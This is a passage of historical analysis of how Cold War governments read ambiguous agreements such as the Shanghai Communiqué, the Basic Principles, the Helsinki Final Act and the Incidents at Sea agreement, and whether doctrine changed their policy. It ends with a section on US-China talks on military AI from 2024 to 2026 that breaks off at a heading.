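Most Cold War agreements were a modus vivendi, and the ones that worked best resembled the decisions of Sunstein's judges. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Soviet Central Committee had incompatible reasons for accepting the test ban, but both knew exactly which explosions it prohibited. Kennan recommended this method, and the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson, in an essay in *Declaratory Diplomacy* (Krepon, Drezin and Newbill 1999), quotes his advice to keep to "strictly specific agreements which left aside all questions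 of motive". The two sides came near an overlapping consensus only on avoiding nuclear war, since Soviet leaders had found a class argument for it and Kissinger a moral one.

### The Shanghai Communiqué

Kissinger took a conventional draft full of common goals to Beijing in October 1971. Zhou Enlai rejected it on Mao's instructions and proposed that each side state its own position, since nobody would believe two enemies of twenty years who suddenly claimed to agree. Kissinger was taken aback but came to see that an open list of disagreements would reassure America's allies.

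In the communiqué of February 1972, China and the United States stated their positions separately. The Chinese wrote that "countries want independence, nations want liberation and the people want revolution", and backed the communists in Vietnam and Korea. The Americans wrote that they supported individual freedom and would keep their commitments to South Korea and Japan. Both accepted the Five Principles as rules for relations between states, whatever their social systems. They also agreed that neither would seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and that both opposed any other country's attempt to do so, by which they meant the Soviet Union.

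On Taiwan, China called the island's liberation an internal affair. The Americans acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait held that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. They did not challenge that position, though neither government had asked the people of Taiwan, who lived under martial law. The Americans also restated their interest in a peaceful settlement and made the withdrawal of all their forces from the island an "ultimate objective", which they would move toward as tension in the area eased. An American official could say that his government had merely reported the one-China position, while a Chinese official could say that the United States had stopped disputing it.

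Nixon told Americans when he returned from China on 28 February that there had been no secret deals and that he had given up no commitment to any other country. Chinese newspapers printed the whole communiqué, including the American half, so readers could see that the two governments still disagreed about Korea, Vietnam and revolution. Within the Chinese Communist Party, leaders presented Nixon's visit as a success for Mao's method of exploiting quarrels among enemies.

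Kissinger thought the opening was harder for the Chinese to explain than for the Americans. In a talk on 7 March, transcribed in the Nixon Foundation's *HAK Briefing For White House Staff 3 7 72* (2019), he said Americans could justify it on pragmatic grounds, while the Chinese leaders had needed to reorient their whole pattern of thought. For them, "some basic principles had to be found to explain why this was done". He was right about Beijing but a little complacent about Washington. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley, who had travelled with Nixon, wrote that the United States had lost its sense of moral mission.

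### The Basic Principles

In April 1972 Kissinger was in Moscow to prepare the next summit. He told Nixon that they had "a far stronger and more substantive document than Peking" for the final communiqué, and that they had avoided the danger of Beijing's "nightmarish confrontations" (Kissinger, 1972, *Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*).

Three days earlier, Brezhnev had handed Kissinger a Soviet draft on the foundations of relations between the two countries. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation*, Brezhnev called it a considered proposal of the government and the Central Committee. He joked that if Kissinger weakened it, he would announce in public that the blame lay "squarely with Dr. Kissinger". Under the draft's first article, the two sides would recognise peaceful coexistence as "the sole acceptable and essential basis of their mutual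 relations".

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the final version of the *Basic Principles of Relations* (American Presidency Project) on 29 May. The first principle keeps the Soviet phrase "peaceful coexistence", to which the two powers agree there is "no alternative" in the nuclear age. The second principle contains two promises missing from Brezhnev's draft. The powers would "always exercise restraint in their mutual relations", and they recognised that efforts to obtain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly" were inconsistent with their aims. Nixon had been demanding Soviet restraint since 1969, so the Americans probably asked for these additions.

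Each government then explained the document to its own side. Nixon reported to Congress on 1 June in an address broadcast live on radio and television. According to the diary of his aide H. R. Haldeman, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Nixon had worried beforehand that the speech had no "cheer lines". Georgi Arbatov, director of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, explained the agreements to the Soviet party in the journal *Kommunist* the following February. The table compares the speech in Ballotpedia's *Richard Nixon's address to joint session of Congress (June 1, 1972)* with Arbatov (1973), *On Soviet-American Relations*.

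| Words in the document | Nixon to Congress | Arbatov to the party |
|---|---|---|
| "Peaceful coexistence" | Two nuclear powers must "coexist peacefully", because a nuclear war would have only losers | The Americans have accepted a principle they used to call an "insidious invention" of the communists |
| "Restraint" | Covers smaller conflicts elsewhere that could drag the powers into war | Not discussed; he stresses the promise to avoid military conflicts |
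| "Unilateral advantage" | Not mentioned | A welcome contrast to the American belief in "military superiority" |
| "Equality" in security | No power on earth is stronger than the United States, and none will be | The two sides are equal in the field of security |
| No "special rights or advantages" in world affairs | Neither power intends to create spheres of influence | Soviet policy rejects deals between the two powers at other countries' expense |

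Nixon used the verb "coexist" and avoided the Soviet noun "coexistence". The text promised restraint in the two powers' "mutual relations", but he stretched that promise to cover other countries' wars. The third principle gave him some basis for this, because it said the powers would do everything they could to prevent conflicts that would increase tension. Arbatov read the clause on unilateral advantage as a limit on American weapons, and American officials later cited the same clause against Soviet conduct in Africa.

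Both men acknowledged that the rivalry would continue. Nixon warned that Soviet leaders would remain "totally dedicated competitors". Arbatov repeated the party's line on class struggle and wrote that relations with the United States would in the historical sense remain "relations of struggle". He attributed the change in American policy to socialism's growing strength and to failure in Vietnam. But neither told his audience that the other side understood the new rules differently. Nixon called them a "road map" that each country now had to follow.

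Foreign readers were less impressed. According to Time, The Times of India thought the Soviet leaders had given up more at the summit, because they had not insisted that Nixon lift his blockade of North Vietnam's harbours. If so, they had already held back in a smaller conflict when they signed the promise of restraint.

American officials had seen a vague declaration go wrong before. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin promised the countries of liberated Europe free elections and governments "broadly representative of all democratic elements". The three leaders defined none of these terms and promised only to consult each other if all three thought it necessary, as Larson recounts in the collection by Krepon and colleagues. When the Americans asked for consultations on Romania, where communists were taking over, Molotov replied that none were needed. Larson thinks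 Roosevelt probably wanted to put the best face on Soviet domination so that Americans would not turn isolationist again. Instead, the broken promise gave them a reason to distrust Moscow.

### From the Middle East to Afghanistan

The two governments went on praising the Basic Principles. When Brezhnev visited the United States in June 1973, they promised the document's "continued scrupulous implementation", according to the communiqué published by the American Presidency Project. They also signed an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, 1973). It cites the Basic Principles in its preamble and commits both sides to consult each other urgently whenever there seems to be a risk of nuclear war.

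On 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and flown their diplomats' families out, but had not told Washington. American critics called this a breach of the promise to prevent dangerous situations. In the Soviets' defence, Brezhnev had warned Nixon in June that war was likely, and great powers do not readily reveal an ally's war plans. Both powers then flew weapons to their allies. When Israeli troops kept advancing after a ceasefire, Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that if the Americans would not join him in sending forces to stop them, he might have to consider acting alone. The Americans put their forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, on alert.

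The crisis passed quickly, but Moscow soon had its own complaint. Kissinger negotiated Israel's first withdrawals largely without the Soviet Union and drew Egypt, Moscow's most important Arab ally, over to the American side. This seemed a very clear unilateral advantage. Yet Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* shows that in November 1974 Ford and Brezhnev were still describing relations based on "peaceful coexistence and equal security".

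The war in Angola did more damage. When Portugal gave up the colony in November 1975, three movements were fighting to succeed it. The United States was secretly funding two of them, and South Africa had invaded to help the same side. The third won the war with Soviet weapons and Cuban troops. The Senate voted in December to cut off the American money, and the House agreed in January, so Americans felt that only their side had practised restraint. Kissinger told senators in January 1976 that the Soviet Union had never before acted militarily at such a distance to impose a regime of its choice. Soviet newspapers replied that détente had never meant freezing social change. Under Soviet doctrine, Moscow was helping a liberation movement, which coexistence had always allowed.

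In July 1977 Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a mostly Somali region of Ethiopia. The Soviet Union had armed Somalia for years but now backed Ethiopia, where officers calling themselves Marxists had taken power. It flew in weapons and advisers, and about 15,000 Cuban soldiers helped drive the Somalis out by March 1978. The Soviet Union had a much better case for intervening here than in Angola, since Ethiopia was a recognised state defending its own borders and most African governments took its side. Officials in Washington cared less about these details than about seeing Soviet airlifts and Cuban troops again. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, later said that the second missile treaty lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden.

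In June 1978, Carter complained that détente seemed to mean "a continuing aggressive struggle for political advantage" to the Soviet Union. Readers of Arbatov could have known this five years earlier.

In late December 1979 Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, killed its communist president, Hafizullah Amin, and installed another. The Soviet government said it was answering an Afghan request for help under a treaty of friendship signed the year before. Few outsiders believed this, because Soviet soldiers had just killed the head of the government that had supposedly invited them. Brezhnev told Pravda that the alternative was to let imperialists turn Afghanistan into a military bridgehead on the Soviet border. He was treating the country almost as he had treated Czechoslovakia. Carter responded by asking the Senate to put off its vote on the missile treaty and stopping most grain sales to the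 Soviet Union.

The two powers would have quarrelled over these wars even without the Basic Principles. Soviet weapons had been killing Americans in Vietnam for years before 1972, and Americans had not called that cheating, because Moscow had never promised to stop. After 1972, an American who opposed a Soviet airlift could also call it a broken promise. Larson concludes that the crisis-prevention agreements of 1972 and 1973 probably increased tension, because they led the American public to expect an end to superpower competition.

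### Helsinki

The Soviet Union had wanted a European security conference for about twenty years, mainly to gain acceptance of the postwar frontiers. According to Larson, Kissinger agreed to one in return for Soviet concessions on missiles and Berlin, and to please West European governments. Kissinger thought the result would be meaningless because it repeated the United Nations Charter and West Germany's treaties with its neighbours.

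In the Final Act of August 1975, 35 governments accepted ten principles. The third declared all frontiers in Europe inviolable, as Brezhnev wanted. The first still allowed frontiers to change peacefully and by agreement, which West Germany needed to keep reunification possible. The sixth forbade intervention in a state's internal affairs. The seventh committed governments to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights and duties". A separate chapter, known as the third basket, contains practical promises on visits between relatives, marriages across frontiers and the circulation of newspapers.

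Before he left for Helsinki, Ford told Americans of East European descent that the document was neither a treaty nor legally binding, and that the United States still did not recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. He was answering critics such as The Wall Street Journal, which had run an editorial headlined "Jerry, Don't Go". In Helsinki, he said that history would judge the conference by the promises that governments kept. He gave the two audiences different emphases, but the statements were compatible, because a promise can be morally serious without being law.

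Brezhnev told the conference that no government should try to dictate to other peoples how to manage their internal affairs. At home, Soviet leaders presented the Final Act as the political conclusion of the Second World War. They relied on the sixth principle to make the seventh harmless. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that some Politburo members worried about the human rights clauses, and that Gromyko reassured them that they were masters in their own house.

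The governments had also promised to publish the text, and Soviet newspapers printed all of it. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others announced that they would monitor how the Soviet government carried out the Final Act. Their Moscow Helsinki Group collected complaints from religious believers, national minorities, prisoners and people refused permission to emigrate, and sent reports to the other signatories. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents, including the playwright Václav Havel, issued Charter 77, in which they asked their government to observe the Final Act and two United Nations covenants it had ratified.

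The dissidents cited a text that Brezhnev had signed and Pravda had printed, so they did not have to prove that Marx was wrong or ask a foreign power for help. Soviet leaders made the dissidents' task even easier in October 1977, when they copied the ten Helsinki principles, including respect for human rights, into Article 29 of the new constitution.

The authorities could not easily answer this argument, but they still punished the people who made it. Police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. By September 1982 so many members were in prison or abroad that the Moscow group dissolved itself. At review conferences in Belgrade and Madrid, Western diplomats raised their cases as Soviet violations of the Final Act, and Soviet delegates replied that the West was violating the Act's sixth principle. American conservatives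 had first objected that the Act recognised Soviet rule in Eastern Europe, but they began to cite Soviet violations of it as proof that Moscow could not be trusted.

### Geneva

In a joint statement after their first meeting, in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", that they had to prevent any war between them, nuclear or conventional, and that neither would seek military superiority.

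Reagan had used almost the same sentence in a radio address in April 1982, so he could adopt it without giving anything up. Gorbachev conceded more, at least on paper, by agreeing that nobody could win a nuclear war, because his party had previously guaranteed that such a war would finish capitalism. Larson points out that the old Soviet claim had encouraged Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and others to speak of prevailing in a nuclear war themselves. She argues that the Geneva statement weakened such talk and the officials on Reagan's side who favoured it.

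The two leaders still gave different accounts at home. Reagan told Congress on the evening he returned to Washington that he had not gone in pursuit of "some kind of illusory détente". He also defended his Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for shooting down missiles from the ground and from space. Gorbachev told the Supreme Soviet that the agreement on nuclear war was of fundamental importance and that the arms race must stay out of space. He thought a country that could shoot down its enemy's missiles was seeking superiority. Reagan believed that missile defences threatened nobody, and he offered to share them.

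Reagan and Gorbachev went on arguing about missile defence for years, and the dispute ended their next summit, at Reykjavik in October 1986, without an agreement. Their 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" survived because neither side disputed its meaning. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States affirmed it together in January 2022, and seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began to hint at using nuclear weapons. The statement is easy to affirm partly because it does not require a government to do anything.

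### Which double readings last

Ambiguous wording lasted best when neither government needed to settle the question soon. Washington and Beijing could leave Taiwan's final status vague for decades as long as neither tried to decide it. But Washington and Moscow had to interpret "restraint" whenever a civil war broke out in Africa or Asia, and they did not control when that happened. Their allies and clients could also force the issue by going to war, as Egypt and Somalia did.

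It also helped if people at home knew about the disagreement. A Chinese or American reader of the Shanghai Communiqué could see what the other side still believed, so nobody could discover it later and feel cheated. Larson writes that the officials who negotiated general principles with Moscow often knew the two sides understood the words differently, but ignored this to get an agreement. The public did not know, and "grew disillusioned when the rhetoric proved to be empty".

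Larson recommends promising specific acts that the other side can check. This works for missiles and nuclear tests. Helsinki is a harder case, because some of its promises were quite specific and Soviet citizens could check them every day, yet they still led to charges of cheating because Soviet leaders had never meant to keep them. It is risky for a government to sign a clause because it expects never to have to honour it, since people with a stake in the clause may read it.

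In August 1982 Washington and Beijing issued another, less careful communiqué, in which the Reagan administration said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Reagan wrote privately that the reduction depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, a condition Beijing did not accept. Arms sales, unlike the island's status, came up for decision every year. When President George H. W. Bush sold Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft in 1992, China accused him of breaking the agreement.

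## Whether doctrine changed what governments did

At Helsinki, Soviet leaders signed promises on human rights that they did not mean to keep, and their doctrines about peace may have been no more sincere. A new doctrine might have led a government to cooperate with its enemy. Leaders might also have adopted it to explain a decision they had already made for other reasons, or used it as cover while they did the opposite.

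To judge whether a doctrine changed policy, a historian can look at which came first, what leaders told each other in private, and what they did when following the doctrine went against their interests.

| | Timing | Private records | Conduct when the doctrine is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine caused the cooperation | Leaders hold the new idea before they change policy | They use the idea to persuade each other | They keep to it |
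| Doctrine followed the decision | Policy changes first | They talk about danger or money | They keep to it while the original reason lasts |
| Doctrine covered something else | Either order | They contradict what they say in public | They break it where nobody can see |

None of this evidence is conclusive on its own. A leader may hold a belief for years before he dares to announce it. Politicians also argue for political advantage in private, as Khrushchev did in 1955 when he condemned Malenkov for a view he soon acted on himself. And a doctrine that did not motivate the leader may still have mattered if his colleagues found it harder to block him because of it.

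### Gorbachev's New Thinking

Gorbachev is the best test, because he changed both doctrine and policy within four years and historians can read records of many of his private discussions. His doctrine, New Thinking, put humanity's common interests above class interests. He argued that nuclear war and ecological damage threatened everyone, that no country could be safe while its rival felt unsafe, and that every nation should choose its own social system. Like Khrushchev, he claimed Lenin's support, telling a group of foreign writers in October 1986 that Lenin had ranked the interests of social development above those of any one class. Lenin had written something like this in 1899, but about politics inside Russia.

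| Date | Change in doctrine | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| August 1985 | | Moscow stops its nuclear tests without waiting for Washington |
| March 1986 | The party adopts a new Programme without the class-struggle formula | |
| February 1987 | | Gorbachev agrees to settle intermediate-range missiles separately from missile defence |
| December 1987 | | INF Treaty |
| May 1988 | | Soviet troops begin to leave Afghanistan |
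| July 1988 | Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze openly rejects the class-struggle formula | |
| August 1988 | Yegor Ligachev defends the class view | |
| December 1988 | Gorbachev calls at the United Nations for relations between states without ideology | He announces a cut of 500,000 troops |

The 1986 Programme left out the 1961 phrase about class struggle but kept much of the old class analysis, so a loyal official could easily have missed the change. The CIA's *The New CPSU Program* (1986) found few specifics in the new text but judged that it "effectively opens up new options to Gorbachev".

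Shevardnadze made the change plain on 25 July 1988, when he told a conference of foreign policy specialists that the struggle between the two systems was "no longer a determining tendency of the present era". Ligachev, the second most powerful man in the party, answered him in August in a speech to party officials in the city of Gorky. He warned that any approach to foreign policy not based on class "just sows confusion among Soviet people and among our friends abroad" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). He also said that working on problems common to humanity did not mean slowing down the struggle for national liberation. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, soon rebuffed Ligachev in public, but in September the head of the KGB, Viktor Chebrikov, repeated much of what Ligachev had said.

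Trotskyists thought Shevardnadze had confirmed their long-held suspicions of Moscow. In an article from that August, the World Socialist Web Site accused Soviet leaders of cynically abandoning the government they had installed in Kabul for the sake of peaceful coexistence with imperialism. The Left Communists had made much the same charge against Lenin in 1918.

Gorbachev settled the dispute at a Central Committee meeting on 30 September by moving Ligachev from ideology to agriculture, and Chebrikov soon lost control of the KGB. A writer in The New York Review of Books called the reshuffle a coup because Gorbachev had planned it in secret and summoned the committee's members suddenly. Baruch Hazan traces the reshuffle to Shevardnadze's speech. But Ligachev had also used his Gorky speech to demand strict limits on political reform, so foreign policy was probably only part of the reason.

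### What Gorbachev told the Politburo

Shevardnadze's speech cannot have caused the INF Treaty, which Gorbachev had signed seven months earlier. The new Programme came before the treaty, but Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing before the party published even the draft. He seems to have changed doctrine and policy together, gradually. Shevardnadze, his foreign minister, openly attacked the old formula only after both countries had ratified the treaty.

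The troop cuts came after the argument. Gorbachev raised them in the Politburo on 3 November 1988, five weeks after the reshuffle. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev (1988) noted that Gorbachev was clearly nervous and had tested the idea three days earlier on Shevardnadze, Yakovlev and two other officials. Gorbachev began with a question young communists had asked him, "why do we need such a big army?" The premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, warned that they could not raise living standards without cuts.

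At the United Nations on 7 December, Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million within two years, whatever happened in negotiations with the West. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from allied countries by 1991, according to the text in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988). He wanted to take ideology out of relations between states, but he said that "we are not giving up our convictions, philosophy, or traditions", as *Gorbachev Ends the Cold War* records.

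He spoke differently in the Politburo three weeks later. In the minutes published by the National Security Archive (1988), he described an influential Western view that Reagan's military build-up had convinced Moscow that expansion had no future. He said this view was obviously harmful, because if an American administration believed it, that administration would keep arming and intervening abroad. He also told his colleagues that they could not yet admit, even to the party, that its economic plans depended on the cuts.

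Gorbachev was therefore hiding a financial motive behind a principled one, but he may still have believed in the principle. Chernyaev also recorded him saying privately in 1986 that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. If he had still expected an invasion, he would hardly have given up so many tanks, even to save money.

Gorbachev could have cut the army without giving up the class struggle, as Khrushchev had. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced a reduction of 1.2 million troops, more than twice as many as Gorbachev, and a year later he was still describing coexistence as a form of struggle. He suspended the reduction in 1961 during the Berlin crisis. Gorbachev carried out his cuts while the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe was falling apart, which is better evidence of his conviction than his speech.

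### Ideas or economic decline

Scholars still disagree about why Gorbachev did all this. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that economic pressure drove Soviet policy and largely produced New Thinking. Soviet growth had slowed for years while the army and foreign clients remained very expensive. Western companies were also spreading research and production across many countries, and the Soviet bloc, largely shut out of this, fell further behind in technology.

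Ligachev's memoirs are some of the best evidence for Brooks and Wohlforth's case. He wrote that the economy could not function normally with a military budget that took 18 percent of national income. If the leading defender of the class view also wanted to spend less on weapons, spending cuts must have appealed for reasons other than New Thinking. Brooks and Wohlforth limit this claim to the political leaders, who agreed on a smaller army and a cheaper empire, and do not extend it to the generals.

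The political scientist Robert English replies that decline gave Soviet leaders a reason to change something but did not determine what. In *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000), he traces New Thinking to scholars and officials who came of age under Khrushchev, read Western books and met foreigners. Many had formed these ideas by the 1970s, before the economic trouble became severe. Chernyaev was one of them, and Gorbachev chose to listen to him. Brooks and Wohlforth reasonably answer that such people had little influence until the old policy had become too expensive. But Brezhnev's immediate successors faced much the same economy and did not adopt New Thinking.

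Matthew Evangelista stresses friendships between Soviet and American scientists in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). In July 1986 a private American group, working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban. In 1963 Khrushchev had refused even one inspection a year. Economic decline explains this change poorly, since letting in American seismologists saved no money. The INF Treaty didn't save much either, because it covered only a small part of either arsenal, although it removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Evangelista's scientists help explain why Soviet leaders accepted inspectors, but they had much less to do with the decision that the country could not afford its army.

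In 1989 New Thinking conflicted with what earlier Soviet leaders had regarded as a vital interest. As communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, Gorbachev, who had promised nations a free choice, kept the several hundred thousand Soviet troops there in their barracks. An invasion would have lost him Western trade and credits, which fits Brooks and Wohlforth's argument. But the troops were already in place, and China's leaders had just had demonstrators shot in Beijing and stayed in power, so Gorbachev's beliefs probably counted for more here than in the decision to cut the army. Those beliefs did not rule out force everywhere. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed more than a dozen people in Lithuania, which Moscow still regarded as part of the Soviet Union.

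The same dispute arises over Khrushchev. Paul Marantz's *Prelude to Détente* (1975) treats his revisions of doctrine as real changes that prepared the way for later agreements. The 1956 revision came seven years before the test ban, but Soviet leaders had already withdrawn their troops from Austria and met Eisenhower at Geneva in 1955, so they tried the new policy before they rewrote the doctrine. After the revision, any official who wanted an agreement could cite the party congress to support it. But the revision did little to restrain Khrushchev over Berlin and Cuba.

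Mark Haas explains enmity between states by ideological distance, which is how much their leaders disagree about how to govern at home. The greater the distance, the more each side's leaders expect conflict and fear that their own citizens will copy the other side. On this view, Americans became less afraid of the Soviet Union when Gorbachev began to allow freer speech and contested elections.

Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, fits the theory well. According to *Document No. 26*, an edited set of Politburo notes, he concluded that the reforms were fundamental on 27 May 1988, when he read in Pravda the party's proposals for its coming conference. The INF Treaty, signed almost six months earlier, had not convinced him. A few days after Matlock read the proposals, a reporter in Red Square asked Reagan about the "evil empire", and Reagan said he had been talking about another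 time.

Other evidence fits less well. The National Security Archive (2018) reports that the incoming Bush administration was reluctant to compromise with Gorbachev, even after he had given up the class struggle and announced the troop cuts. Nixon had gone to Beijing during the Cultural Revolution, when the two governments' beliefs were very far apart. Ideological distance seems to have affected how much governments trusted each other more than whether they could make a deal.

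Gorbachev probably wanted a smaller army for economic reasons, and gave up Eastern Europe without a war partly because of his beliefs. He needed the doctrine most for the second decision. Ligachev could accept fewer missiles, but he objected to leaving revolutionaries and allies to manage alone, because he thought supporting them was part of the party's purpose.

### A treaty that Moscow broke in secret

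The clearest case of doctrine serving as cover is the Biological Weapons Convention of April 1972, in which governments promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union sponsored it with the United States and Britain, and Soviet officials praised it as a step towards disarmament. The Soviet leadership then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. From about 1974 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military cause only in 1992.

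The convention had no inspectors, so Soviet leaders could publicly approve it while secretly breaking it, and the party never had to discuss the contradiction. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues justified their work by the belief that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but Soviet secrecy made the belief hard to correct.

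The programme also continued under New Thinking, and Soviet scientists were still working on these weapons when Gorbachev spoke at the United Nations. A Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work, and by May 1990 Gorbachev had received a written report on it from a Politburo colleague. Historians disagree about how much he knew before then. A Western government that judged Soviet compliance by Soviet doctrine would have been badly wrong in the years when that doctrine was friendliest. Inspectors could check missiles under the INF Treaty, and Soviet conduct on missiles largely matched Soviet statements.

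### Smallpox

Alibek says the Soviet programme also produced smallpox as a weapon, although the Soviet Union had proposed eradicating the disease and supplied most of the vaccine. Sandakhchiev ran a Siberian laboratory that Alibek identified as part of the weapons programme. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, Sandakhchiev recalls that each superpower suspected the other of wanting to turn smallpox research into weapons while they worked together on eradication.

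Cooperating against smallpox needed little argument. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate the disease, quoting Thomas Jefferson rather than Lenin to his audience in Minneapolis. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* describes his reasons as practical. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936 but still had hundreds of cases a year because people brought it in from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Every country had to keep vaccinating as long as the virus survived anywhere, and Zhdanov thought one eradication campaign would cost less.

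Rivalry delayed the smallpox eradication campaign for years. The Americans were backing a malaria campaign that gave the Russians no role, and they showed little interest in a Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox. They changed their minds in 1965, when the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging their reputation in poor countries. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* concludes that the Cold War first prevented collaboration and later became one of the main reasons for it.

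American officials then justified the campaign differently to different audiences. President Lyndon Johnson presented it as international cooperation that could rise above the Cold War. Another official, explaining American health aid to a domestic audience, called disease and poverty the best breeding place for communism. A hard-line anti-communist could therefore support the campaign as a way of beating the Soviet Union, even though it used Soviet vaccine.

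| Contribution | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine given directly to affected countries, 1958–79 | 1.4 billion doses | 190 million doses |
| Vaccine given through the WHO's fund, 1967–84 | More than 298 million doses | 2.4 million doses |
| Direct payments to the programme | | 25 million dollars |

The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of smallpox vaccine used, according to Manela. The United States was the largest donor to the WHO, which paid for part of the programme from its own budget. Smallpox was killing an estimated two million people a year in 1967, and health workers had eradicated it ten years later.

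The political leaders paid little attention after approving the work, so doctors and mid-level officials could run it. Donald Henderson, the American who led the programme, remembered a Soviet official telling him that Moscow had checked him out and found him honest. Ideology intruded at the end, when a Soviet co-author of the final report insisted on removing a Solzhenitsyn quotation that had encouraged the staff. But doctrine had helped at the start. The Soviet Union had stayed away from the WHO for a decade, and Manela connects its return with Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence. Zhdanov did not have to defend working with capitalists, because his leaders had already approved it in general.

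### The two navies

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and maneuvered dangerously. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making low passes near an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and Moscow accepted in 1970. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft but agreed to the general rules of conduct that the Americans preferred.

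The US and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, four days before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles. It required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks or shine lights on each other's bridges. Officers from both navies would meet every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or mention coexistence.

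Incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years, according to a retired American admiral cited in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). The exact numbers depend on what officers chose to report, but *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) also finds a substantial fall over the first decade. During the Middle East war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Their governments came close to a confrontation, but the navies had no serious incident.

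The agreement also outlasted détente. In April 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around an American ship, the Harlan County, in the Barents Sea. Some officials wanted to postpone the annual meeting, but a Pentagon legal adviser persuaded them that it was the proper place to complain about violations (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment. In September 1983, Soviet ships harassed crews searching for the wreckage of a Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter had shot down. The Americans protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped.

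American and Soviet officers could both defend the agreement as a way to keep their sailors alive. The Soviet Navy also cared about its standing at home, where the army had always come first. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought that Soviet naval officers valued the agreement because it set them apart from the other services and let them deal directly with the United States Navy. When the Americans treated them more coolly at the 1980 meeting, the Soviet officers were hurt and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

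## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI, and how each described it

Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese officials agreed to talk about AI, to set up a line for reporting incidents, and to keep humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration says the two countries also reached a wider agreement on military AI, but China has not published one. Nothing the two sides have written on AI is as precise as the rules the American and Soviet navies adopted in 1972.

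| Date and place | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials | An exchange of views, with no joint text |
| November 2024, Lima | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026, Beijing | Donald Trump and Xi | An agreement to hold talks between the two governments |
| September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | A named dialogue and a channel for incidents |
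| November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Human control of military decisions, according to the American side |

### From Geneva to Beijing

At the first official talks, on 14 May 2024, the Americans raised what they saw as Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The delegations did not meet again while Biden was president.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their own accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of them, since neither was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine, and it gave neither a way to check on the other. But because it covered a single decision, both sides knew what would break it. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report from May 2026,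 notes that little further cooperation had followed.

Trump visited Beijing in the middle of that month. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". A few days later the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that they would hold a dialogue. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he said its purpose was to develop and govern AI for the benefit of the whole world, and did not mention non-state actors. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told AFP that it might help to discuss American chip exports in separate meetings.

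### Two lists from one summit

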